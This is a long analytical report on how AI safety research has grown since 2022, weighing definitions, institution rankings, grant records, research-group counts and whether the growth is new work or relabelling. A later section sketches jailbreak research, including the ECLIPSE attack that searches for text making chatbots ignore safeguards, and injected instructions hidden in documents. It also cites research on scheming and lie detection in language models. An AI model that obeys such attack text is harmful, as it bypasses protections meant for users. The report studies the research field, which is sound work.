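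Silva uses the narrow definition mainly because it matches the one in AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the risks that would lead a company to restrict a model. Most of these frameworks include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among those risks, but not discrimination. Silva notes two exceptions, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the model developer Cohere. Silva also wants to avoid counting ordinary improvements in reliability as safety. ETO addresses the same concern with a milder rule that excludes general gains in accuracy or efficiency.

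Silva adopts this definition to criticise it. Silva finds that none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities, and argues that the line between safety and ethics depends on who is harmed rather than how severely. Silva acknowledges that this result follows partly from the rules, which place most research on social bias in the ethics class. A better test uses all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and only 3 of them describe racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others show that toxicity filters or alignment training harm speakers of African American English. Their authors present this work as ethics research, even though it concerns the side effects of safety measures.

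The frontier definition is also less focused on catastrophe than it sounds. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, are about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming, or methods for controlling a model that may be working against its users. Interpretability accounts for 761, and the rules include it even when the model is a toy that can't cause harm. The abstracts of 37% of the safety papers don't describe any harm. Someone who objects that much of ETO's count has little to do with catastrophic risk could say the same of Silva's.

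*What Is AI Safety?* distinguishes the concept people believe they are using from the one that guides their decisions in particular cases, which may help explain why the argument persists. Researchers who define safety as reducing harm from AI may still leave fairness papers off a safety reading list. In that case, a survey of their definitions would support a broader count than a study of which papers they treat as safety work.

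The dispute over words reflects a dispute over priorities. Roytburg and Miller describe a common complaint among ethics researchers that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI already harms. An opposing complaint is that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for engineers to act on. Researchers on both sides have reason to care how their work is labelled, because a growth figure for "safety" can influence which areas funders think are short of money.

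Instead of drawing a single boundary, a count could weight papers by relevance, so that a fairness or robustness paper added a fraction of a paper to the total. Critch does something similar for whole areas of AI research, assessing each by how much work in it might help to reduce existential risk. The weights would be at least as open to dispute as the boundary is now, and the Tracker's creators have found that language models are poor at judging relevance to existential risk.

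## Universities, grants and research groups behind the papers

Most published AI safety research seems to come from people outside the companies and nonprofits best known for it. Many of them probably work at universities, but nobody appears to have measured directly how much of the growth since 2022 came from academia. The evidence is scattered across rankings of institutions, a comparison of selected universities and companies, acknowledgments in conference papers, grant records and lists of research groups.

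### The leading institutions

ETO counts a jointly written article once for each organisation involved, however few of the authors work there. The table lists the universities and research institutes with the most safety articles in ETO's 2019–2024 edition. The last column gives the number of those articles in the most-cited tenth for their publication year.

| Institution | Articles | Citations per article | Highly cited articles |
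|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 | 126 (20%) |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 | 145 (25%) |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 83 (17%) |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 452 | 73.5 | 86 (19%) |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 | 93 (21%) |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 (21%) |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 53.0 | 73 or fewer |
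| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 27.5 | 73 or fewer |

No institution dominates. The eight totals add up to 3,735 articles, less than 7% of the roughly 56,000 in ETO's count. Removing any articles counted twice would lower that share.

Tsinghua has more highly cited articles than Carnegie Mellon, although its average article has far fewer citations. Its articles may be newer, given China's faster growth. A few widely cited papers can also raise an average considerably.

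The ranking partly reflects the size of the institutions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a national network of institutes, and Carnegie Mellon has one of the largest computer science schools in the United States. ETO doesn't report what fraction of each institution's AI research is about safety. It also pools all six years, so the table can't show which universities expanded their safety research after 2022.

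Companies account for little of ETO's total. The most prolific company has 363 articles, followed by Microsoft with 326 and IBM with 241. The top ten companies' counts add up to 1,787, so they contributed to at most about 3% of the articles. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them, though 76 articles would have been enough for tenth place. This is partly because ETO's broad definition covers much work that has little to do with the companies building the most capable models. The remaining articles come from smaller companies, hospitals and government laboratories as well as universities, and some have no known affiliation.

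### Universities and companies compared

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out those on safety and reliability, a category they defined broadly to include policy research and work on bias.

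They also used fractional counting to adjust for joint authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half the paper's citations.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, unadjusted | 795 | 383 |
| Safety papers, fractional | 438 | 255 |
| Safety share of generative AI papers, fractional | 12% | 16% |
| All generative AI papers, fractional | 3,578 | 1,527 |
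| Citations per generative AI paper, fractional | 22 | 78 |

Fractional counting lowers the university paper count by 45% and the company count by 33%, probably because the university papers have more co-authors at institutions outside the study. The ratio of university to company papers falls from about 2.1 to 1.7. ETO's rule has the opposite effect because it gives full credit to every institution on a paper, however many there are.

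Neither ratio estimates the university share of all safety research. Strauss and colleagues chose the institutions by hand, and adding Georgia Tech or Tsinghua would have raised the academic total. They also collected research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not comparable posts from universities. Their definition, however, raises the universities' share by including research on ethics and bias, which comes mainly from academics.

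Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, each have far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. These totals can depend heavily on a single paper. One OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations seems to be missing from the data, and including it would raise OpenAI's total for generative AI by nearly three-quarters.

The university share of published papers can also rise because companies publish less. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding results for competitive reasons. If universities keep publishing 60 safety papers a year while companies start withholding half of their usual 40, the university share rises from 60% to 75%.

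### Safety organisations and funders in conference papers

The Tracker's creators looked for signs of a connection between its safety papers and the established safety field. They searched the opening page and acknowledgments in each paper's full text for names from a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.

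| | 2019 | 2026 (partial) | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a tracked connection | 5 | 150 | 30 |
| Papers without one | 4 | 804 | 201 |
| All safety papers searched | 9 | 954 | 106 |

The share of papers with a connection fell from 56% in 2019 to 16% in 2026, which the Tracker's post calls "slightly shrinking". The 2019 figure is based on only nine papers, so it is more reliable to compare 2026 with all the earlier years combined. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a connection over the whole period. Excluding 2026 leaves about 450 of 1,350, or a third, so the share roughly halved in 2026.

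The search's creators estimate that it missed about 10% of affiliations, for instance when a paper credits a mentor deep in an appendix. Correcting for that would raise the share of 2026 papers connected to the tracked organisations and funders only from 16% to about 17%. Even if the search had missed half of the connected papers, more than two-thirds of the 2026 papers would have come from outside those organisations and funders.

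"Outside" papers are not necessarily academic, because the search checks for names on a list rather than types of employer. Engineers at a bank, a telecoms company or a government laboratory could write a safety paper without matching the list. Many of the papers that do match are academic. The list includes Mila, an AI institute in Montreal whose members include university professors. A university laboratory with no other link to the safety field also gets a tracked connection if it thanks a listed funder for a grant.

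Identifying the academic papers would require classifying every author's employer and setting a rule for papers with both academic and non-academic authors. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the need to identify affiliation types can limit a study's coverage and accuracy. The Tracker's results show how much the choice of rule matters. When any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind ranks first with 107 safety papers, ahead of OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. But Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107, and when only the lead organisation counts, MATS ranks first with 48, followed by Mila with 46.

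The second ranking favours MATS and Mila. The Tracker counts a fellowship programme as a paper's host even if the authors mention it only in the acknowledgments, and it credits noncommercial organisations more readily than companies. Many MATS papers may also have university authors, so a high rank for MATS doesn't mean that academics weren't involved.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on risks from advanced AI, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, only about 5% of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund appears in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. A student's travel grant can count the same as a multi-year laboratory grant in these figures, and they don't show whether the researchers would have written the papers without the money.

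Acknowledgments can also leave out the original source of a grant. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to pass on to researchers working on machine learning safety. A professor paid from that grant might thank only NSF, and the Tracker could then record no connection to Open Philanthropy.

### What grant records show

Professors usually win a grant before publishing the research it pays for, so a count of grants could show academic interest in safety before the papers appear. There appears to be no published count of safety grants from NSF, UK Research and Innovation or the European Union's research programmes that covers the years before and after 2022.

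The closest substitute is *Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS searched for AI awards made by NSF's computing directorate in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and found about 1,000 possible matches a year. It drew 100 at random from each year, read their titles and abstracts, and sorted them by main purpose. About 10% to 15% of AI funding each year went to "trustworthy AI", which FAS defined as robustness, interpretability, fairness and privacy. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Including awards with a secondary interest in these subjects raised the five-year figure to about 18%.

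FAS found no overall trend, which is hard to reconcile with its finding on privacy. Privacy's share of the money rose from under 1% to over 6% (from 0.1% to about 5% in the summary), while the other three areas showed no clear change. A rise of at least five points should be visible in a total of 10% to 15%. The small samples probably explain the mismatch. Some of the 100 awards each year were not about AI, so a category with 6% of the money might contain only a few awards, and one large grant could change its share considerably.

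The study is a useful baseline, but its last fiscal year ended in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. It also shows that program names are a poor substitute for reading abstracts. NSF spent about $20 million a year on programs devoted to trustworthy AI, or 2.5% of the agency's nearly $800 million for AI research. The hand count gave a share at least four times as large, although it covered only the computing directorate.

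#### A programme with "safe" in its name

In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a programme partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Learning-enabled systems have a part that learns from data. NSF offered $10 million a year for two years and expected to make about nine awards each year.

The call lists robustness as its first example of safety, followed by reliability under uncertainty and resilience to rare, severe events. A project to keep a tumour detector accurate on scans from an unfamiliar hospital could qualify, but the resulting paper would count as safety research only under the broad definition.

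The call also excludes research on protecting systems from attackers, which seems to rule out defences against chatbot jailbreaks. All four definitions compared earlier, however, count jailbreak papers as safety research. The funder's use of "safe" is therefore broader than the frontier definition in one respect and narrower in another.

NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, on 31 October 2023. All 11 project titles in NSF's list contain "safe" or "safety", and none contains "robust", "trustworthy" or "alignment". The projects' goals include keeping power grids safe in unusual conditions, stress-testing software for self-driving cars, and detecting inputs unlike those a system was trained on. Only two projects are clearly about generative AI. One, at Harvard, seeks mathematical guarantees for systems such as ChatGPT, and the other, at the University of California, Los Angeles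 and the University of Illinois, tests and enforces limits on what AI programs generate.

A search for "safety" in award titles would record 11 new safety projects in 2023, even if some of the researchers had worked on robustness for years. NSF told applicants to start their titles with "SLES", for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so titles with that prefix would enter the count when the programme began and stop when it ended, whatever happened to the underlying research.

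Other funding for AI safety research is described in terms such as "trustworthy AI". GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* places the same programme among NSF's efforts on trustworthy AI. A title search for "safety" would miss a later award to Lehigh University, listed in NSF's *OpenTrustLLM* record, because its title refers to "trustworthiness", although its abstract mentions AI safety. A search of NSF titles would also miss work on the safety of generative AI funded by TRAILS, a University of Maryland institute whose name refers to trustworthy AI.

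#### What a proper count would need

A systematic study would begin with every AI award from a funder, including its abstract, start date and amount. It would apply the same definitions to every year and have people read a sample from each year, including awards that the search had rejected. It would also total separately the awards from programmes with "safe" or "trustworthy" in their names, so that readers could see how much of any increase came from a new funding label.

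The study would also have to merge duplicate award records, because NSF lets universities submit a joint project as separate proposals, which can produce several records for the same research. The 11 projects announced in 2023 had 18 university participants, counting a university once for each project it joined. If each participant had its own record, there would be 18 awards for 11 projects, an overcount of 64%.

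A denominator is as important for grants as it is for papers. GovCIO Media reports that NSF funded about 500 new AI projects in fiscal 2023 and spent over $800 million on AI. The first 11 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects would be about 2% of those projects and 1.4% of that money. Many awards run for three or four years, so a study would also have to decide whether to count a grant in the year it starts or spread its money over the life of the award.

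### Counting research groups

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that studies AI safety and governance, defines research groups by what they publish, because a group's name can be a poor guide to its work. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) looks at the last two or three authors on each paper, who in computer science often supervised the work. A group qualifies if one of these researchers has appeared in that position on at least three papers about frontier AI safety.

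Concordia counted 13 groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, after it adopted a stricter publication standard. It removed five groups that had published too little to meet the new standard, merged two at Tsinghua whose relevant work had the same leader, and added four, so the lower count doesn't mean that groups closed.

By December 2024 the number had risen to 24, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). University laboratories accounted for most of the increase, though the number of company laboratories rose from two to five. Chinese institutions published about 18 frontier safety papers a month in 2024, compared with about seven in 2023, but output was steady during 2024. Concordia suggests that more researchers may have made safety their main subject.

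The number of key groups may also have grown because the count covered a longer period. The May count used papers from about 13 months, and the December database covered about 20. A professor who publishes one frontier safety paper every six months would have two by May and three by December, so the group would become "key" without publishing any faster. Concordia's monthly averages imply that the database roughly doubled in size between the two dates, as did the number of groups. If Concordia counted only the most recent year's papers in December, this explanation doesn't apply, and the increase is better evidence of new specialisation. These are not Concordia AI's latest figures, since it released a new edition of its China report in July 2026.

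The publication rule includes groups that a search by name would miss. One of the four additions in May 2024 was Peking University's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab, whose researchers had studied how language models represent beliefs. Shanghai AI Laboratory was also on Concordia's list. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes that the laboratory has produced several relevant works, although safety isn't its stated focus.

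An institution can also be announced before it produces much research. The Shanghai city government established an AI safety and governance laboratory in July 2024, but Concordia AI had seen no news of its activity by early 2025. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In Chinese, it is called a research "network", which suggests that at least some of its members already worked elsewhere. Counting it as a new group could count those people twice.

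#### New group or new name

There appears to be no census of university groups that have started or changed their names since 2022. To build one, a researcher could begin with groups that now describe their work as AI safety, then look up archived copies of their web pages from before 2022. An old page under another name at the same web address is strong evidence that the group isn't new.

The next check is staff lists, which can show whether a new group has added researchers to the field. For example, a university might open an "AI Safety Laboratory" in 2024 with ten members. If eight of them were listed in 2021 on the page of the same professor's "Robust Learning Group", the university has probably renamed a group. If eight came from other universities after 2022, the group is new to that university, but the field may have gained nobody. Only members who are new to research, or who used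 to work on other subjects, add to the number of people studying safety.

The members' earlier papers help to distinguish these cases. They may show that the group did the same work under its old name, or that it changed subject without changing staff. Employment dates matter too, because when a professor moves to a new university, their old papers can make a new laboratory look old. The Tsinghua merger shows why these checks are worthwhile, because two names on Concordia's first list turned out to refer to one professor's work.

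### Staff estimates

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, tried to count people instead of papers. He estimated that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 600 in 2025 (two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one). He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

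The doubling compares an estimate made in 2022 with one made from a longer list in 2025, so some of the increase may come from organisations that the first list missed. The 2025 list gives one staff figure and a founding year for each organisation. The figures for organisations that existed in 2022 add up to 386, which would make the rise to 604 only 56%. That calculation probably understates growth, because it uses the 2025 number of safety researchers at Anthropic, for example, as the number for 2022.

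Universities appear on the list mostly as individual professors' groups. About 16 active entries are university groups, with a combined total of about 130 full-time equivalents, a little over a fifth of the list's total. They include MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, dated to 2021, and David Bau's interpretability group, dated to 2022. New York University's Alignment Research Group is listed as founded in 2022 and closed in 2024.

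Shi Feng's group at George Washington University, founded in 2024, is the only entry from after 2022 that the list identifies with a university or a professor. It has three full-time-equivalent staff. Most of the recent additions are companies, nonprofits and government bodies. Taken at face value, the list would mean that academia contributed almost nothing to the growth in staff after 2022.

That conclusion would be wrong, because the method can't detect most academic growth. If an established professor turns from image recognition to language-model safety, no new organisation opens. If the professor already has an entry and hires five students, the list shows a larger group but not when it grew. The list's dates also mark different kinds of events. It dates Max Tegmark's group to 2022, but he had been a professor at MIT for well over a decade by then, so the year probably marks a change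 of subject.

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the method counts people at self-described AI safety organisations, while many academics do safety research without using the label. The list includes 10 full-time equivalents at the centre, but the researcher estimated 18. McAleese agreed that the list omits people who aren't fully focused on safety, such as a language-model researcher who divides their time between alignment and ordinary performance tests.

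The same critic pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list includes only one, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, although Concordia had counted 24 by the end of 2024. Researchers could also apply Concordia's rule to American and European universities, since it requires only a set of safety papers and their author lists. With a fixed time window for each year, it would show how many professors had begun to publish safety research regularly, whether or not their laboratories had changed names.

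## How much of the growth is new work

The number of safety papers can rise because conferences accept more papers, language models become a popular subject, established researchers change their topic or label, or new people enter research. These causes overlap, so the shares of growth attributed to each would add up to more than 100%. For example, three of them apply to a doctoral student whose first paper is about chatbot safeguards and appears at a conference that has doubled in size. Published data allow a good estimate of the effect of conference growth and a rough one for language models. There is much less evidence on who the new authors are.

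### Larger conferences

From 2022 to 2025, growth in the Tracker's count of safety papers equals growth in accepted papers multiplied by growth in safety's share:

744 ÷ 48 = (12,249 ÷ 4,998) × (6.07% ÷ 0.96%)

15.5 ≈ 2.45 × 6.3

If safety had kept its 2022 share, the three conferences would have accepted about 118 safety papers in 2025, so conference growth alone explains about 70 of the 696 additional papers. If the conferences had stayed the same size while safety's share rose, they would have accepted about 304 safety papers, an increase of 256. The remaining 370 or so additional papers result from both factors rising together. On a logarithmic scale, which divides this joint effect between the two factors, conference growth accounts for a third of the rise and safety's larger share for two-thirds.

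Researchers may also have moved between conferences. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compares where the same authors published before and after 2020. The share of their papers at language-processing conferences fell and the share at general machine learning venues rose, whichever year near 2020 was the dividing line. Some safety papers in the Tracker might therefore have gone to a language-processing conference had they been written a few years earlier. This shift is unlikely to explain much of the growth, because Silva covers both kinds of conference and finds about the same rise in safety's share from 2023 to 2025.

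### Language models as a subject

ETO counts over 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024 and puts their growth at 886%, which is nearly a tenfold rise, or 58% a year. By the earlier estimate, safety research under ETO's broad definition grew only about 160% over the same period. The Tracker's safety count rose 41-fold, though from nine papers. Much of the work under the frontier definition is about language models, while the broad definition includes a large body of work on other kinds of AI.

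Separating growth in safety research from growth in language-model research requires knowing what share of language-model papers are about safety. No source gives that share directly for the Tracker's conferences, but the survey *LLLMs* reports how many papers at ICLR, one of those conferences, matched its list of 90 language-model keywords.

| Year | ICLR papers | Matched a language-model keyword | Safety share, Tracker (three conferences) | Safety papers per 100 language-model papers |
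|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,094 | 143 (13%) | 1.0% | about 7 |
| 2023 | 1,573 | 251 (16%) | 1.5% | about 10 |
| 2024 | 2,260 | 674 (30%) | 4.2% | about 14 |

The last column assumes that the other two conferences had the same proportion of language-model papers as ICLR. On that assumption, the growth in safety papers from 2022 to 2024 has three parts:

7.7 ≈ 1.8 (larger conferences) × 2.3 (more language-model papers) × 1.9 (more safety papers per language-model paper)

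The spread of language models was the largest of the three factors (2.3), but safety research also roughly doubled relative to language-model research (1.9). Both figures are uncertain. The language-model keywords also match papers on other subjects, which probably made up a larger fraction of the matches in 2022, in which case 2.3 is too low. The 1.9 figure counts every safety paper as a language-model paper. That was less accurate in 2022, so safety work on language models probably grew by more than this figure suggests.

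The table also helps explain the jump in safety papers between 2023 and 2024. The share of ICLR papers matching a language-model keyword nearly doubled that year, while safety's share at the three conferences rose 2.7-fold.

#### Safety's share of language-model preprints

*LLLMs* also has figures for preprints. A language model rated how far each abstract discussed the limitations of language models, and a second step sorted the abstracts that did so by topic. The model's ratings matched those of human annotators about as well as the annotators matched one another. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.74 between the model and the annotators and 0.75 among the annotators. The table shows the percentage of language-model preprints on arXiv that discussed each limitation.

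| Limitation | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security risks | 1.04% | 2.74% | 3.78% | 3.68% | 3.5 |
| Alignment | 1.87% | 3.78% | 4.51% | 5.23% | 2.8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1.28% | 4.14% | 4.64% | 4.40% | 3.4 |
| Privacy risks | 0.83% | 1.03% | 1.11% | 1.23% | 1.5 |
| Bias and fairness | 3.73% | 4.14% | 4.25% | 4.12% | 1.1 |

A paper can appear under several topics, so adding the rows would count some papers more than once. Security and alignment grew as a share of language-model research, while bias and fairness barely did. Language models' popularity can't explain that difference, because it would have raised the number of papers on every topic without changing their shares.

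The share of papers on hallucination rose as much as the share on security, and the frontier definition excludes most work on truthfulness. Researchers were writing more about model failings of all kinds. Among papers on limitations, the share on security rose only from around 9% to 11%.

Most of the gain also came early. From 2023 to early 2025, the shares of language-model preprints on security and on alignment each grew by a little over a third, while the proportion of preprints matching a language-model keyword nearly doubled, from 20% to 38%. Later growth in preprints on these two topics therefore came more from the expansion of language-model research than from a shift in attention within it.

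### What the papers study

Most of the growth has been in a few topics. The table compares Silva's topic counts with the Tracker's.

| Topic | Silva, 2020–2025 | Tracker, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (35%) | 657 (28%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19%) | 286 (12%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18%) | 457 (20%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (6%) | 298 (13%) |
| Safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers | 124 (6%) | 199 (9%) |
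| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 113 (5%) | 164 (7%) |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 (1%) | 101 (4%) |
| Other | 209 (10%) | 166 (7%) |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of Silva's safety papers and 60% of the Tracker's. The two differ most noticeably on the topics closest to catastrophic risk. The Tracker has 55 papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, compared with Silva's 11, and 34 on scheming and deception, compared with 14. This may be partly because 43% of the Tracker's papers are from 2026, which Silva doesn't cover, and these topics were almost absent from the early proceedings.

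The labels for individual topics could also be wrong. Silva's second model assigned 85% of the papers tested to the same broad topic group as the first, with a kappa of 0.83. That test included ethics papers and did not check the finer topics within each group.

Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the Tracker's largest topic in 2023. In Silva's data, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, even as the number of papers rose from about 19 to 417. Agent foundations fell from 18% to 0.6% because other kinds of safety research grew at these conferences while the number of agent foundations papers hardly changed, at about 6 in 2020 and 8 in 2025.

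All the large topics existed in some form before ChatGPT. Researchers had spent years attacking image classifiers, explaining neural networks and training systems on human preferences. Few of the papers cover topics, such as scheming, that have no obvious predecessor in mainstream machine learning. A list of topics therefore doesn't show how much of the work is new.

### Whether the authors are new

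No published study appears to track individual safety researchers over time, so it is unclear how many of those who published after 2022 had previously worked on robustness, privacy or fairness. Roytburg and Miller come closest, but they combine all years in one co-authorship network. About half of the repeat authors in their data have published both safety and ethics work, but the network does not show whether they moved from ethics to safety, moved the other way or worked on both throughout.

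A study of language-model research shows what the missing evidence might look like. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) collected 16,979 language-model papers posted to arXiv between January 2018 and early September 2023. They checked whether each paper's first author had an earlier arXiv paper on language processing. The share of first authors without one rose from 41% in 2022 to 50% in 2023. Among last authors, who are often supervisors, the share rose from 29% to 39%.

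Of the 2,746 first authors in 2023 without an earlier language-processing paper, 57% had published in another field. They had published more on software engineering, robotics and security than experienced language-processing authors had. They were also more likely to write about the privacy and adversarial risks of language models, which suggests that some security researchers were applying their skills to a new kind of system.

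Researchers in many other fields did the same. In Movva and colleagues' data, language models were the subject of 0.8% of papers in arXiv's category for computers and society before 2023, and 16% in 2023. A robustness researcher who switched from image classifiers to chatbots that year was following a trend across computer science, and might have done so without any special interest in AI safety. But the data end before the jump in conference papers, and safety authors may differ from language-model authors in general.

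#### A test that would settle it

A similar study of safety could identify the first and last authors on safety papers from 2024 and 2025, collect everything they published in the five years before 2023, and classify those earlier papers by the same rules.

| Most common earlier work | Likely source of the growth |
|---|---|
| Safety, under the same definition | Existing safety researchers publishing more |
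| Robustness, privacy or fairness | A change of topic or of label |
| Other machine learning | Researchers entering safety from elsewhere |
| No earlier papers | Newcomers to research, often students |

The results would need a comparison group. A finding that 40% of last authors on safety papers had worked on robustness would be striking if the figure for all machine learning papers were 10%, but not if it were 35%. First authors are often students, so in any growing subject many would have no earlier papers. A new student in an established robustness laboratory adds a person to the field without necessarily bringing a new line of research, so supervisors' records matter too.

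*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* has a suitable method for established researchers. It calculates how each author's mix of venues changed and averages the changes over authors. A safety version would use topics instead of venues. But the original study includes only authors with at least three papers on language processing from the earlier period. A similar rule for safety would exclude newcomers, who would have to be counted separately.

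Even complete publication records would not show whether an author changed topic or only relabelled similar work. For authors in the table's second row, somebody would have to read papers from before and after the switch and compare the problems they address, their methods and their results.

### The argument that growth is relabelling

Sceptics can point out that the large topics are old and that researchers have reasons to rename their work. The word "safety" attracts money and attention, as the titles of the NSF awards suggest. A robustness laboratory can enter a safety count by relabelling its existing programme as AI safety. It can enter Silva's count by moving from image classifiers to chatbots.

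Alignment training is perhaps the sceptics' clearest example, since it is now a standard step in building chatbots. Xue and colleagues group preference alignment with reasoning and long-text processing under language-model topics, and list safety and robustness separately. A paper on a more efficient way to learn from users' preferences may be part of ordinary product development, even if its abstract mentions human values.

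In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues raised the related concern that AI safety benchmarks, standard tests that researchers use to compare models, may not measure progress in safety. "Safetywashing" means presenting general improvements in capability as gains in safety. Silva cites the paper as a reason for keeping reliability research in a separate class. The concern about benchmarks differs from the claim that researchers have renamed their old work, because a benchmark can measure safety poorly even if its creators have only ever worked on safety.

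#### What relabelling would predict

Fairness and privacy researchers do not seem to have renamed their work as safety on a large scale, because ethics papers did not become scarcer at the conferences where safety grew. The machine learning and language-processing conferences Silva covers published at most 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 836 in 2025. Bias and fairness also kept a steady 4% of language-model preprints. Some researchers may have switched to safety, but others must have replaced them.

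The evidence on robustness supports the sceptics more. Khanbayov and Kurban found that robustness declined relative to other topics at five conferences. This could be because researchers moved to jailbreaks and stopped using the term "robustness", or because the number of robustness researchers grew more slowly than the number working on other topics.

Silva's topic counts limit how much of the growth could come from relabelling work on robustness and interpretability. Even if all the papers on red-teaming and adversarial robustness were from 2025, removing them would leave 733 of that year's safety papers, as calculated earlier. Also removing the 417 or so on interpretability and related work would leave 316, still nine times the total for 2020. Removing alignment training too gives no useful limit, because there are 398 papers on it, more than the 316 left, and Silva doesn't give their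 number by year. Anyone who regards all four topics as old work can therefore still argue that relabelling explains most of the growth.

#### The reply that a new object can mean new work

Attacks on language models differ from the older attacks on image classifiers in ways that affect the research. In the standard image attack, a researcher changes pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The correct label stays the same, so the attack succeeds if the classifier gives a different one. A chatbot can give many acceptable answers to a request, so the researcher has to decide which answers count as harmful and find a way to judge thousands of them. An attacker can also use ordinary language, spread a request over several messages or hide instructions in a document that the system reads, so defences that assume tiny changes to pixels don't carry over directly.

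One example in *LLLMs* is evidence both that the research is new and that it continues older work. ECLIPSE, an attack from 2024, searches for text that makes a model ignore its safeguards when added to a harmful request. Searching for an input that causes a failure is the older idea, from image research, but ECLIPSE uses a language model to do the searching and aims to make a chatbot produce prohibited content. Its reported average success rate is 92% against three openly available models and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

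Other questions hardly came up for image classifiers. *LLLMs* also cites a 2023 paper on whether language models have beliefs and whether researchers could use those beliefs to detect lies. In that paper, existing methods failed to generalise in basic ways. A researcher with a background in interpretability could have written it, but it would be odd to call it an old result with a new label.

The reply is persuasive for work like this, but weaker for a paper that runs a known attack on one more model. It is also about whether the problems are new, so it can hold even if most of the authors are established researchers. To find out how common each kind of paper is, reviewers could read a random sample from 2025 and judge whether each paper's main result was already known, or easy to predict, from work before 2022.

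### What paper counts cannot measure

A count gives every accepted paper the same weight, whether it reports a major result or a small variation on an earlier method. Authors can raise the total by splitting one project into several papers. Peer review sets a minimum standard, but conference acceptance is weak evidence that a result is important or will hold up.

Paper counts are also a poor guide to influence. Movva and colleagues found only 21 papers from OpenAI in their collection, but on average those papers were more highly cited than 90% of papers from the same period. Among the 50 most-cited language-model papers of 2023, 60% had an author from industry, compared with 27% of all that year's papers. Citations are an imperfect measure too, because researchers cite work they consider mistaken, and a company can adopt a method without citing anything.

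It is even harder to judge whether the research has reduced risk. Almost 94% of Silva's safety papers rely on automated metrics, while 0.8% draw on deployed systems and 0.4% audit one. Most of the papers can therefore show that a method improved a score, but not that it prevented harm in use. About a fifth of Silva's safety papers design attacks, which may help developers repair a weakness or help others exploit it. To measure the effect on risk, researchers would need to track which deployed systems adopted particular methods and compare how often those systems failed before and after adoption. The companies that run the systems probably hold much of the necessary data.
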